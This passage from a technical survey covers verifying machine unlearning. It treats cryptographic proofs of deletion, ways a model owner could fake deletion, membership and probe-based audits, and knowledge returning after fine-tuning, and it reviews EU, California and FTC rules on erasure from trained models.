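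*Trusted hardware* uses a special processor instead of a cryptographic proof. The processor runs a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't tamper with, then signs a statement of the program it ran and its output. This takes far less computation than a proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention limited memory, difficulties with GPU computation, and side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing.

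### One deletion from start to finish

In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, the owner keeps one list of training records and another of deleted records, and commits to both. A deletion goes as follows:

1. The owner and the users agree on three functions: one sets the starting weights, one trains on new records and one deletes records. All three are deterministic, and the agreed settings can include a random seed.
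2. The owner commits to the starting weights and two empty lists, and proves that the weights came from the agreed function.
3. Alice and Bob send their records, and each record gets a unique identifier. The owner trains on them and commits to the new model and the longer training list. It proves that it used the agreed training function and that none of the new records is on the deleted list.
4. Alice asks for deletion. The owner runs the deletion function and moves the hash of her record from the training list to the deleted list.
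5. The owner commits to the new model and lists, and proves that it made the update correctly. The proof also shows that the deleted list has lost no entries and has none in common with the training list.
6. The owner proves to Alice that her record is on the deleted list. Since the lists don't overlap, it can't be on the training list.

For the last step, the owner stores the deleted list as a *hash chain*, in which each hash combines an entry with the previous hash. Alice receives the hash just before her entry and all the entries after it. She adds her own entry, recomputes the chain to its end, and compares the result with the published commitment.

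Someone also has to check the proof for every later update, or the owner could put the record back. Either all users do this or they appoint an auditor they trust. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that, if the hash function and the proof system are secure, no owner with realistic computing power can prove a deletion, return the same record to the training list, and still pass every check.

### Masking records and randomizing minibatches

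*zkUnlearner* leaves the committed dataset unchanged and adds a committed mask, with a 1 for each record to keep and a 0 for each record to delete. For linear regression on the whole dataset, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i} \sum_i b_i\,(\hat{y}_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

where $b_i$ is the mask value for record $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. If Alice's $b_i$ is 0, her term disappears and the average covers only the other records. The owner then retrains with this mask and proves the result. It must combine each new mask with the previous one, so a 0 can never turn back into a 1.

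With a fixed dataset, the owner can't add new records during retraining. The equations also keep the same form from one request to the next, and outsiders can't see how many records the owner has deleted. But the proof takes every committed record as an input, even those it multiplies by zero, so the owner has to keep Alice's record to prove that it no longer uses it. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, the owner needs to keep only the hash.

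Neither design by itself stops an owner from choosing minibatches that imitate the ones containing the deleted example. This is harder than forging a training record, because each proved step starts from the exact weights the last one produced, so small mismatches build up. It also saves no computation, since the owner still has to retrain. The remaining motive is to get a model closer to the old one.

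*zkUnlearner* removes most of that choice with a *verifiable random function*. The owner's secret key turns an input into a random-looking number, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number is correct. These numbers determine the minibatches. With 256 records, one of them deleted, and minibatches of 10, a forger could otherwise choose from about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ combinations at every step. With the random function, an epoch offers only 26 minibatches, and the owner has to take them as they come. (The printed formula for picking a record can never select one of them, presumably because of a slip.)

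This works only if the owner can't redraw the random numbers. The owner registers its key with an outside authority, but someone other than the owner should also set the inputs, and the owner should commit to the order of its data before it learns the random numbers. *zkUnlearner* criticises the earlier protocol for offering no such protection and for working only when every step uses the whole dataset. The second criticism seems wrong, since Eisenhofer and colleagues tested SGD with minibatches of one example. Including the seed in the agreed settings would also leave the owner little choice of minibatches.

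Random minibatches don't help if another record has nearly the same gradient as the deleted one. The owner then has to prove, at every step, whether any record in the minibatch has a gradient within a set distance of the deleted record's gradient. Choosing that distance is difficult, because gradients shrink as the model learns, and late in training many unrelated records could fall within it. *zkUnlearner* also leaves open what to do with a match. Deleting the matching record could violate the rights of whoever supplied it, and a malicious user could exploit a rule of deleting matches to get other people's data removed.

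### What a proof costs

The table covers systems from 2022 to 2026. The two linear-regression and small-network runs are from Eisenhofer and colleagues, and the 50-record step is from *zkUnlearner*. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure for VGG-11, an image classifier, which comes from an earlier system called Kaizen. The last two rows are measurements from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

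| Computation proved | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 100 records with 10 features, three epochs | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Network with four hidden units, same amount of data | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
| One step on 50 records, network with four hidden units | 0.94 s | 0.2 s |
| One step of VGG-11 | About 15 min | Not given |
| One fine-tuning step, 7-billion-parameter language model | 4 min 13 s | 40 s |
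| One fine-tuning step, 13-billion-parameter language model | 5 min 27 s | 47 s |

The linear regression involves only about 12,000 additions and multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Proving the 7,812-step run from *Unrolling SGD* at Kaizen's speed would take 81 days.

Xia and colleagues explain that proofs take so long because AI chips are built for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while proof systems use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value and gradient. Proving one fine-tuning step of the 7-billion-parameter model requires allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it can run on one 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

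*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced that fine-tuning system, now called VeriLoRA. The system uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to those weights. VeriLoRA's step on the 13-billion-parameter model is the largest training computation in Xia and colleagues' November 2026 survey. A proof for 1,000 steps on the smaller model would take about three days on one GPU.

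VeriLoRA's developers estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured a factor of 11,100, but this implies that an ordinary step takes only 0.023 seconds. A single pass over the 2,048-token input would take about 0.09 seconds even at the GPU's top speed, so their baseline probably doesn't cover the whole model.

Verification can also take longer than training. An auditor with the same GPU and full access to the data and weights could repeat a VeriLoRA step faster than they could check its proof. A proof is still useful if the owner wants to keep the data and weights private, or if different hardware would give slightly different results. Some systems make verification much faster. *zkUnlearner*'s proof is 192 bytes, and neither its size nor its verification time grows with the number of steps. However, the system needs a *trusted setup*,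 a one-time preparation that took 8.9 seconds in the tests, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers from it can forge proofs. Eisenhofer and colleagues avoid a trusted setup. A variant of their proof system cuts verification to one second, but raises proving time to about 34 minutes and requires a one-time preparation that takes the user eight minutes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run.

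An owner could save work by proving less. With the sharded training described earlier, the owner would only need to prove that it retrained the affected shard. It could also commit to intermediate results during training and later prove a random sample of the steps. Xia and colleagues describe a system that does this for fine-tuning, using trusted hardware to rerun the sampled parts. The system lengthened training by 11–36%, far less than a full proof would, but for a 14-billion-parameter model it had to store up to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. A small sample can also easily miss the few steps that used one person's record.

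Liang and colleagues have the owner prove a finished model's score on test texts, without proving any of the training steps. The owner commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main parts of this proof take 131 seconds, however long training lasted. An auditor could use it to obtain a trustworthy loss on the deleted record without seeing the weights, but the proof doesn't show how the owner arrived at those weights.

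Proofs of training also make the training procedure public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. They hide the data and the weights, but the verifier must know which computation the owner is proving, and many companies treat their training procedure as a trade secret.

### Models built to forget on request

*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo et al., 2026) prepares a model during training so that its owner can later delete classes without retraining. It places a fixed matrix $C$, called a *passport*, between the two LoRA matrices, so the change to the original weights is $BCA$ instead of $BA$. Each passport corresponds to a different class of images to forget, and training adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that the model classifies everything correctly except the current passport's class. To "forget" cats, the owner switches to the cat passport. A small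 additional network combines passports when several classes must be forgotten.

Before release, the owner splits the passport into two factors, $C = C_1 C_2$, and publishes only $B' = BC_1$ and $A' = C_2 A$. An auditor who has the private $A$ and $B$ can recover the passport:

$$\hat{C} = B^{+} B' A' A^{+}$$

Here $B^{+}$ and $A^{+}$ are pseudoinverses, which undo the multiplication by $B$ and $A$. If $\hat{C}$ is close enough to the cat passport, the auditor confirms that the released model uses it. The auditor can also compare the model's behaviour with that of a reference model built from the private matrices.

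The public can't do this check, so users have to trust the authority that holds the private matrices. That authority depends on the owner to supply the genuine matrices and to say correctly which passport makes the model forget which class. The owner can also keep the other passports and use them to restore the class in its own copy.

More importantly, the audit shows which setting is active, not whether the data's influence is gone. The shared matrices $A$ and $B$ were trained on cat pictures, and the cat passport was trained on the same pictures to make the model give other answers. A retrained model would never have seen those pictures. TrustErase may be a good way to turn off a behaviour quickly, but it doesn't remove examples as exact unlearning would.

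### What a valid proof leaves out

Even a flawless proof covers only the records the owner committed to. An owner could delete Alice's record, then add the same data again under an invented user's name. The copy would pass every check because its new identifier gives it a new hash. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest a public log of all additions to help detect such copies, but a match wouldn't prove cheating, since an honest user may happen to have the same data. *zkUnlearner* fixes the dataset, which prevents later additions but not copies present from the start.

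ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), could help with near-duplicates. The owner commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request the results of further computations, which could include a search for records similar to Alice's. The search would still miss anything outside the committed data.

A proof also can't cover what happened before the first commitment. Eisenhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with an empty dataset and proving how the owner set the initial weights. VeriLoRA's proofs start from a pretrained language model, so they don't cover any records in its pretraining data.

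The owner could also prove that it carried out the deletion and then keep using the old model. To rule this out, it would have to prove that each answer came from the latest committed model. In the tests Xia and colleagues cite, such a proof took 803 seconds for one 2,048-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model. The owner could also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers (*distillation*). Some of the influence of Alice's record could pass to the new model even though the record is not in its training data, and a proof of that training would still be valid. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not solve the separate problem of proving that the owner has destroyed every copy of the old model and of Alice's record.

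Finally, the agreed deletion function may not remove the record's influence. Eisenhofer and colleagues' security theorem holds for any choice of the three functions, because it concerns which records are on the lists, not what remains in the weights. It would hold even if the deletion function returned the model unchanged. Amnesiac unlearning, which they also tested, would leave the one-weight model at 1.5, while retraining would give 2, but proofs of the two procedures would be equally valid.

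The users therefore have to insist on a function with its own guarantee, such as retraining or a certified method. But weaker functions are faster to prove. When Eisenhofer and colleagues deleted ten of the 100 records from their linear regression, proving the update took 4 minutes 58 seconds for retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds for amnesiac unlearning and 53 seconds for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent was the fastest because it needs no stored updates, whereas amnesiac unlearning requires a proof that the subtracted updates are genuine.

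## What tests on the finished model can show

Replaying a run, recomputing its steps and proving a deletion cryptographically all depend on records that the owner kept or prepared. Without them, an auditor has to test the finished model. The auditor can compare it with models that never trained on the deleted example or with its earlier version, examine its internal activations, or train it a little more to see whether the missing knowledge returns.

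### Membership tests fitted to one example

If a classifier gives an ordinary picture of a cat a 60% probability of being a cat, that reveals almost nothing about its training data. If it gives the mislabelled cat a 60% probability of being a chair, it almost certainly trained on that picture. Hayes and colleagues therefore fit a separate membership test, called U-LiRA, to each example:

1. Train many models on data that include the example, then apply the unlearning method to each.
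2. Train many other models without the example.
3. Take each model's probability $p$ for the right answer and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which tends to follow a bell curve.
4. Fit one bell curve to each group, and see which curve makes the audited model's value more likely.

If unlearning were perfect, the curves would coincide and the auditor could only guess.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They made each model unlearn 40 different sets of 200 pictures, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler test with one rule for all pictures were both right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the simpler test fell below 55%, and U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the simpler test's advantage.

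Unlearning that goes too far can also make an example detectable. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 100 random strings, then tried to remove them by training the model further on other data. The strings were hardest to detect after two epochs of this training. By the tenth, the model assigned them such low probabilities that U-LiRA detected them as easily as before unlearning.

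U-LiRA is less reliable for a single model than for an unlearning method in general. For one picture, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their minibatches. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 0.9 that the picture had been in the training data, but for ten of the models it wrongly concluded that the picture had not been.

U-LiRA also combines two questions that *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates. One is whether an outsider with only the unlearned model can tell a deleted example from one that was never in the training data. The other is whether the model treats the deleted example as a retrained model would. A method that damages the model's answers on all pictures equally could hide which ones the owner deleted and still leave a model that behaves nothing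 like a retrained one.

To answer the first question, Naderloui and colleagues deleted strongly memorized examples along with ordinary ones. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the examples never used in training. After unlearning based on gradient ascent, the test flagged at least 20% of the deleted pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% of the deleted word sequences from Wikipedia text.

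### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

A test refutes a certificate if it tells unlearned models from retrained ones better than the certificate allows. Let $\text{TPR}$, the true positive rate, be the share of unlearned models that the test flags, and $\text{FPR}$, the false positive rate, the share of retrained models that it flags. Certified unlearning requires $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, and a similar inequality holds for the models that the test does not flag. Solving both for $\varepsilon$ gives

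$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{ \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}},\; \ln\frac{1 - \text{FPR} - \delta}{1 - \text{TPR}} \right\}$$

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 unlearned and 1,000 retrained models, and the test flags 200 of the unlearned ones and 10 of the retrained ones. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the two terms are

- $\ln(0.19999 / 0.01) \approx 3.0$
- $\ln(0.98999 / 0.8) \approx 0.2$

The measured rates would put $\varepsilon$ at 3.0 or more if they were exact, but they are estimates from a limited number of models. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 17.6% and the false positive rate is at most 1.83%, which lowers the bound to $\ln(0.176/0.0183) \approx 2.3$. The auditor can therefore reject a claim that $\varepsilon = 1$ but not a claim that $\varepsilon = 3$.

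If both groups consist of unlearned models, as in Naderloui and colleagues' privacy test, the auditor has to halve the result because each group may differ from retrained models by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0$, the test's rates of 20% and 1% give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of about 1.5, ignoring sampling error.

This calculation needs many models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that after ten runs, even a test that made no mistakes gives a bound of zero. With five models of each kind, for example, the true error rates could still be as high as 52%.

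A July 2026 study gets more information from each run by testing thousands of examples at once. The researchers set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 pictures. In each run, they trained a model on all the other data and a random half of these pictures, then made it unlearn that half. Using only the unlearned model, they picked the 3,000 pictures they were most confident about and guessed which ones had been in the training data. Blind guessing would get two-thirds of these right with a probability of roughly $e^{-170}$. Under a certificate, unlearning can raise that probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, so a score of two-thirds implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 85.

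They used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and ten to test them. The table gives their lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, at 95% confidence, for three methods without a valid certificate:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare's plays |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update with noise | 142.5 | 4.2 |

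The Hessian-based method's certificate covers only convex losses, and the bound of 142.5 shows how little it means for a neural network.

A low bound is much harder to interpret than a high one. The bound for gradient ascent was 79.5 on pictures and 0.17 on Shakespeare. Gradient ascent may have worked far better on Shakespeare, or the test may have been much weaker there. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited a certified method that limits the size of the weights and adds noise. The bound was close to zero even when the certified $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, which is almost no guarantee. Audits come closer to the certified value on simple convex problems, but on two of these, the bounds were still only 2.3 and 11.1 for a certified $\varepsilon$ of 100.

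A low bound can also hide failures on individual records, because a few strongly memorized pictures hardly affect a score based on 3,000 guesses. It does not show that the model resembles a retrained one, because the audit compares unlearned models with one another and misses any damage they all share.

### Comparing the model before and after deletion

An owner who still has the original model can compare its predictions on the deleted data with the new model's. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, do this for language models. For each token of an answer, they subtract the new model's log-probability from the original model's, then average these differences to get the gap. If every token's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the gap would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. They call a method *auditable* if the gap is reliably larger for deleted texts than for kept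 ones.

Their November 2026 study scored eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors:

| Criterion | Methods that met it | Methods that partly met it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap separates deleted texts from kept ones | 8 | 0 |
| The model no longer gives the deleted facts | 7 | 1 |
| An outsider can't tell which texts the owner deleted | 4 | 3 |
| The model keeps its other knowledge | 1 | 0 |

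None of the eleven met all four criteria, but four of them met three. The first and third criteria conflict because a large change that reassures the owner's auditor can also help an outsider identify the deleted texts.

Auditability in this sense is weak evidence of removal. An unlearned model should show the same gap as a retrained model, which may be small for an ordinary text, but this measure is high whenever the gap clearly separates the two sets. For example, in Tiwary and colleagues' remedy, they train the unlearned model until the average gap on deleted texts is at least 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. They then let the original model, which still carries the full influence of the deleted data, draft the answers, and they reject any draft with a large gap. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a tenth of the authors deleted, this raised the average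 auditability score from 0.944 to 0.997, where 1 means perfect separation.

### Looking inside the network

A classifier's last layer turns internal features into a score for each class. An unlearning method can suppress a class by changing this layer and leave the features almost untouched. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested for this with a *linear probe*, a new last layer trained on the features of all classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives accuracy on one forgotten class:

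| Model | CIFAR-10, model's own answers | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with ascent and further training | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

The random-label method appears to have left the features for CIFAR-10's cat class nearly intact. But the probe still reached 77% on the model retrained without that class, because features learned from dogs and horses help to recognize cats and the probe itself is trained on cat pictures. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained model than on the original. An auditor who took high probe accuracy as proof of remaining influence would fail an owner who had retrained from scratch.

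*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes a test that separates retrained models from approximately unlearned ones better than refitting the last layer does. It fits one linear map from the unlearned model's features to the original model's features, then classifies the result with the original last layer. On MNIST, this recovered the forgotten class with 59% accuracy for retrained models and 84–97% for six approximate methods. Refitting the last layer recovered it with 95% accuracy for retrained models and 95–99% for the approximate methods.

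The November 2026 study by Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, compares activations before and after deletion. The auditor runs both models on the deleted examples and on similar examples that the owner kept. For each example, four measures record changes in

- which internal units are most active,
- the direction of the activation vector,
- which other examples have the most similar activations, and
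- how close the example is to others of its class.

The auditor accepts the deletion if at least two measures changed significantly more for the deleted examples than for the kept ones. The test includes kept examples because any further training changes a model's activations. Without this comparison, the test's accuracy on requests to delete individual examples fell from 96% to 77%.

Zhou and colleagues tested ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photos of faces, with 100 deletions for each combination of dataset, method and type of request. The test correctly accepted 98.9% of deletions of a whole class and 94.9% of deletions of individual examples, which made up 10% of the training data in the main experiments. But when the owner removed only three-quarters of the requested data before retraining, the test still accepted 84% of class deletions and 65% of deletions of individual examples.

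In these accuracy figures, a deletion counts as genuine if the owner ran a recognized unlearning method, including approximate ones such as amnesiac unlearning. The test can therefore show that the model's treatment of the deleted examples in particular has changed, but not that the model matches one retrained without them. A dishonest owner can also pass some behavioural checks without removing what the model learned from those examples.

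### Knowledge that returns after further training

If an unlearning method only suppresses knowledge, a little more training may bring it back. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0% on the facts it was supposed to forget. After it was fine-tuned on a tenth of those facts, its accuracy on the other nine-tenths rose above 60% in the worst case.

More recent studies find the same weakness in models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested withstood fine-tuning, and that nearly all the lost performance on biology questions returned within 200 training steps. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), brief retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU, a common unlearning method, and 30 points after a variant of it. Some other models recovered little,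 mainly because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities.

The extra training data does not have to contain the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data could restore it, and *BLUR* (2025) found some recovery even with text that had little to do with the deleted subject.

Relearning tests need a retrained model for comparison, just as probes do. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) took a model that had never seen TOFU's deleted authors and fine-tuned it on the authors to be kept. Its accuracy on the deleted authors rose significantly because the two sets share patterns. A rise in accuracy after fine-tuning may therefore come from the new data rather than hidden memory.

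*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes this control and so gives some of the clearest evidence. Models that had unlearned a tenth of a dataset were trained again on a tenth of the unlearned data, then tested on how short a prompt they needed to complete the forgotten answers. The retrained model remained poor at this throughout, while models unlearned with RMU recovered much of the ability. One version of NPO, another common method, stayed close to the retrained model, so suppressed knowledge does not always return this easily, though more training or different data might still have brought it back.

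### Compared with checking the training run

Tests on the finished model are most useful when a record had a large effect. A membership test can find traces of the mislabelled cat, but an owner who ignored a request to delete an ordinary cat would probably pass the same test. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a record still influences the model, but they can't rule out remaining influence.

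Methods that follow the training run don't depend on an example having a visible effect on the finished model. An exact replay leaves out the ordinary cat as reliably as the mislabelled one, and a valid cryptographic proof covers both. These methods can establish that the owner followed a procedure, but only if the owner keeps the necessary records and gives the auditor access to them.

The calibrated tests also require some cooperation from the model's owner, because their reference models must come from the same training procedure. They need so many of these models that they are better suited to assessing a removal method before an owner adopts it than to checking one person's request. Membership scores cannot replace verification error, because the two barely correlated in the experiments in *Unrolling SGD*.

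Membership tests and cryptographic proofs can each catch failures that the other misses. A membership test can detect the influence of a hidden copy of Alice's record, which a proof would miss, but it can't show where the copy came from.

A training record can also make a behavioural test more powerful. Differences in minibatch order alone caused U-LiRA to give wrong results on ten of 100 models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues reduce this variation by giving their auditor the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the reference models can use the same ones as the model under test.

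## Data deletion rights and what an audit could prove

Deletion laws cover *personal data*, meaning information about an identifiable person, whereas the methods and tests above concern a training example's influence on a model. Neither the EU's general data protection law nor California's mentions unlearning. Whether an owner must change a trained model after a deletion request depends first on whether the model contains that person's data, and regulators disagree about this.

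### The right to erasure in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a trained model this is usually the owner. Article 17, which Britain kept in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies:

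- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to the use.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The controller can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The list has no exception for cost or technical difficulty, which matters when the data may be in a model that took weeks to train.

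Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to be able to show that it follows the regulation's basic principles, and Article 24 extends this requirement to the whole regulation. The controller therefore has to produce the evidence, but neither article specifies what kind.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, published *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* in 2026. For the report, 32 regulators collected answers from 764 controllers and rated overall compliance as average. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about back-ups, and some controllers had only masked part of the data and counted that as deletion. The EDPB advises controllers to verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and its examples of good practice include software that automatically records deletions.

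None of the seven recurring problems in that report concerns trained models.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) argues in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model does not contain personal data. Software first splits text into short pieces called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's weights then record how tokens tend to follow one another. The DPA considers this a general linguistic pattern with no targeted link to a person, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, both of which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as possible personal data.

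Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the Hamburg DPA doubts that this changes the legal position. The attacks take expertise and money, may be illegal, and require the original training data to confirm that the output is real. On this view, an erasure request can cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model behind it, and even unlawful training would not make using the model unlawful. Denmark's regulator takes a similar view and compares a model to a statistical report.

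The argument from tokens fails because it would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no names, since the file stores each name as character codes that individually identify no one. The relevant test is whether someone can recover the name. The argument about effort is stronger, but the effort required depends on who attempts the extraction. An owner with a full training record already has the data needed to confirm one.

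The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted later the same year, rejects the general rule. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and encoding the data as numbers does not by itself make them anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for everyone whose data it trained on, the likelihood of extracting those data from the model or obtaining them through queries is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A public model may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can access.

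Regulators still do not fully agree. Baden-Württemberg's regulator accepts that a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, was still gathering views in the summer of 2025 through its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*. France's regulator, the CNIL, accepted in February 2025 that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model, but it expects developers to keep up with research on data removal.

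Courts split on a similar question in two copyright rulings in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. A week earlier, London's High Court had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's.

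If the EDPB is right, a model could pass the legal test and fail the comparison with a retrained model, or the reverse. A cat picture may have slightly shifted millions of weights without leaving anything traceable to its owner, so the model could be anonymous even if it hasn't exactly unlearned the picture. An erasure request also covers a person's data wherever they appear, while unlearning removes only the listed examples. If Alice's phone number appears on two web pages and the model's owner retrains without one of them, the model has exactly unlearned that page but may still give out the number.

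### What regulators can order, and what may change

If an owner unlawfully trained a model on personal data, a regulator can order the owner to erase the affected part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, the EDPB says the regulator may order erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. It adds that regulators may consider whether the owner can fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model.

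The opinion mentions unlearning only as an optional safeguard. An owner that relies on *legitimate interest*, a legal basis that doesn't require consent, has to show that people's interests and rights do not outweigh its own. To help show this, it could let people report that a model repeats their data. The owner could then reproduce the problem and assess which unlearning techniques might solve it. The EDPB describes its list of such measures as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

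The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus package. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which might have exempted more models from the regulation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected that change in their October 2026 negotiating position.

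The same position would make it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI. In its statement *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the promised safeguards merely repeat existing duties. People would keep the right to object. Where training relies on legitimate interest, there is no consent to withdraw, so people seeking erasure would mostly have to object or show that the use was unlawful.

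Another part of the Commission's proposal would relax the restrictions on using sensitive data, such as health records, in AI development, but would require the controller to remove any such data it finds, including from models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes an exception for cases where removal would take disproportionate effort, notably if it meant re-engineering the model. The controller would then have to keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching others, so suppression would become a legal substitute for removal.

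None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before negotiations with the member states can begin, and in early October its political camps were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### Deletion rights and destroyed models in the United States

California has gone further than the EU by explicitly including AI models in its definition of personal information. Since January 2025, under an amendment known as AB 1008, the state's privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as an AI system that can output personal information. This is nearly the opposite of Hamburg's position. The amendment does not explain how a business should delete information from such a system.

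The deletion right in section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code is narrower than Article 17 because it covers only information that a business collected *from* the person who asks. This leaves out most of what a developer scrapes from other people's websites. The right also has exceptions for security, repairing faults, and some internal uses that customers would expect.

California's regulations let a business deidentify or aggregate personal data instead of erasing it. They also let a business delay deleting data in an archive or back-up until it restores that system or next uses it for a commercial purpose. An old checkpoint might qualify for this delay while it sits unused, but loading it to replay a training run could end the delay.

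A separate law, the Delete Act, covers data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests sent through a single state website. From 2028, they will also need an independent audit every three years. The audit covers compliance with the Act, which sets no technical test for trained models.

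The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a blunter approach and required companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data:

| Case | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | The photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they deactivated their accounts | The photos of deactivated users, face data collected without consent, and models built with users' face data |
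| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models built with them |
| Ring, 2023 | Employees and contractors had access to customers' private videos, which Ring also used to train algorithms without consent | Certain videos, and models derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and models built with them |

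The Everalbum and WW orders covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. A company could not keep a model by showing that the data had contributed very little to it, so the influence measures in earlier sections would not have helped.

As proof, both orders required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the company had destroyed the models. They did not require a retrained model for comparison, a membership test or a cryptographic proof. A sworn statement gives outsiders nothing to check, but lying in one is a crime. It also covers the claim that no other copy of the model survives, which no technical method in this field can show.

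These were settlements, so no court decided whether the law required destruction. They also punished companies for how they had obtained or used data. They are therefore weak evidence of what a model's owner must do if it trained the model lawfully and one person later asks for deletion.

### Which evidence answers which legal question

| Evidence | Legal question it bears on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
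| Distance to a retrained model | Was an approximate method a reasonable choice? | No law sets an acceptable distance |
| Exact replay | Did the owner stop using the listed examples, in the model as well as in storage? | Earlier training, and copies not on the list |
| Checked training record | Can the owner demonstrate what it trained on? | The owner may have swapped a single example |
| Cryptographic proof | Did the owner carry out the procedure it promised? | Data outside the commitment, and old copies of the model |
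| Behavioural test | Can anyone get this person's data out of the model? | Attacks that nobody tried |

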